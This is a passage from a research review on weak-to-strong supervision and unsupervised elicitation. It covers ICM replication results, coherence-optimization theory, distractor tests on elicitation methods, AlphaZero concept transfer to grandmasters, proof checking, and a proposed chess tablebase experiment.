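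They could not reproduce ICM on two of the datasets, even after confirming their settings with Wen's team. On the gender task, label accuracy peaked near 65% and then fell to about 60%. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. They think larger finetuning runs teach the model something new, which it can't get from its own labels.

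Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability, computed by adding the answers one at a time, each conditional on those before it. They prove that preferring coherent answers is a form of regularization, which penalises complicated solutions to avoid overfitting. Among penalties of this type, one based on the pretrained model gives the best guaranteed accuracy in the worst case, because a pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that generates the correct answers. They write that "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior".

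The theorem therefore gives little assurance about superhuman tasks, where a common mistake may be more coherent than the truth with what a model learned from human text.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested something close to this. They gave Llama pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, so the drop seems to depend on how salient the distraction is. Nearly every method sorted statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even when prompted to judge whether they were true.

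Two of their other tests bear on questions like whether a million lines of code are safe. In one, the model had to rank sequences of computer commands by safety after training without reliable labels on a set in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were harmless, as they would be in practice. No method that learned from that set reached a ROC AUC above 0.75. The best result, 0.87, came from a linear probe trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, though the same approach reached only 0.67 on a smaller model.

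In the other test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. Several methods separated right from wrong maths with a ROC AUC over 0.8, but their confidence was about as high on the opinions. A user therefore can't tell from a high confidence score whether the model has an answer. Instead of ICM, the researchers ran the less compute-intensive procedure that reuses the model's predictions, and they tested no weak-to-strong methods.

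### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, plays better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, so its knowledge can't have come from human text. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero had learned ideas that people lack, and whether people could learn them.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. For a given position, the researchers compared the line that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal features that was more pronounced in the chosen line at every step:

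$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z^+_t \ge v\cdot z^-_t \ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $z^+_t$ and $z^-_t$ are the network's features after $t$ moves of the chosen line and of an inferior one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, keeps the direction simple. Each direction is a candidate concept, a possible reason for choosing that plan.

The researchers first kept only the candidate concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. This earlier version chose the same move as the final one less than 20% of the time. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because features from human games could account for them about as well as features from AlphaZero's own games.

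Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. In total, they solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and 24 of 52 after.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward only to provoke a small pawn move by Black, then retreats the bishop. The pawn move lets White later sacrifice its queen for a knight and a bishop and go on developing its other pieces. Without the provocation, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster had chosen the natural developing move and, after seeing the analysis, called AlphaZero's idea "clever".

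The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. A few easier puzzles in the last round could account for part of the gain. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Even so, the study is good evidence that a system can hold usable knowledge that top players lacked and that did not come from human demonstrations.

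The researchers extracted the knowledge using information that weak supervision doesn't have. They used AlphaZero's own search to separate good plans from bad ones, and its judgement to filter the concepts and mark the puzzles. They didn't test whether labels from weaker players would have picked out the same directions. The GPT-4 students' poor results on chess puzzles are a reason to doubt that such labels would.

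### New answers in mathematics

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer program verifies every step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and that nobody had already published a proof the model could remember. In the gluon problem, Strominger and his fellow physicists can instead put the same numbers into their complicated formula and into any simpler one that a model proposes. A mismatch refutes the simpler formula, and agreement in many cases supports it, but only a proof can show that the two always match.

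If a model's result passes a proof checker and was never published before, the model must have derived it rather than remembered it. This supports the view that a model can produce answers that appear in no existing text. But a proof checker is a perfect supervisor, which weak-to-strong experiments deliberately exclude. If a model fails 999 times and succeeds once, the checker will accept only the success, while a supervisor who is right 60% of the time would also approve hundreds of the failures.

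### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies trained a student on weak labels for a task where it outperforms all people and an independent source can verify the answers. The gender task came closest, but it had only 48 labels and five annotators, its corpus was public, and the model showed almost all of its ability when asked.

Chess offers a way to run such an experiment without pretraining leakage. Computers have worked backwards from checkmate to build tables that give the exact result of positions with up to seven pieces. Researchers could show such positions to amateurs and ask whether White can force checkmate within 30 moves. A self-taught network like AlphaZero estimates who will win and which move is best, but it doesn't output an answer to that question. Researchers could train one linear probe on its features with the amateurs' labels and another with labels from the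 tables, then test both probes and a group of grandmasters on new positions. The network would have learned without human text or games, and the correct answers would come from the tables rather than human judgment.

The probe trained on the tables would test whether the network represents the answer. If that probe beat the grandmasters while the probe trained on the amateurs' labels did no better than the amateurs, the network would hold superhuman knowledge that weak labels failed to bring out. DINO's features showed a similar pattern on tissue slides. If the first probe beat the grandmasters and the second came close to matching it, that would be the first direct evidence that weak supervision can elicit an ability that nobody had demonstrated to the model.
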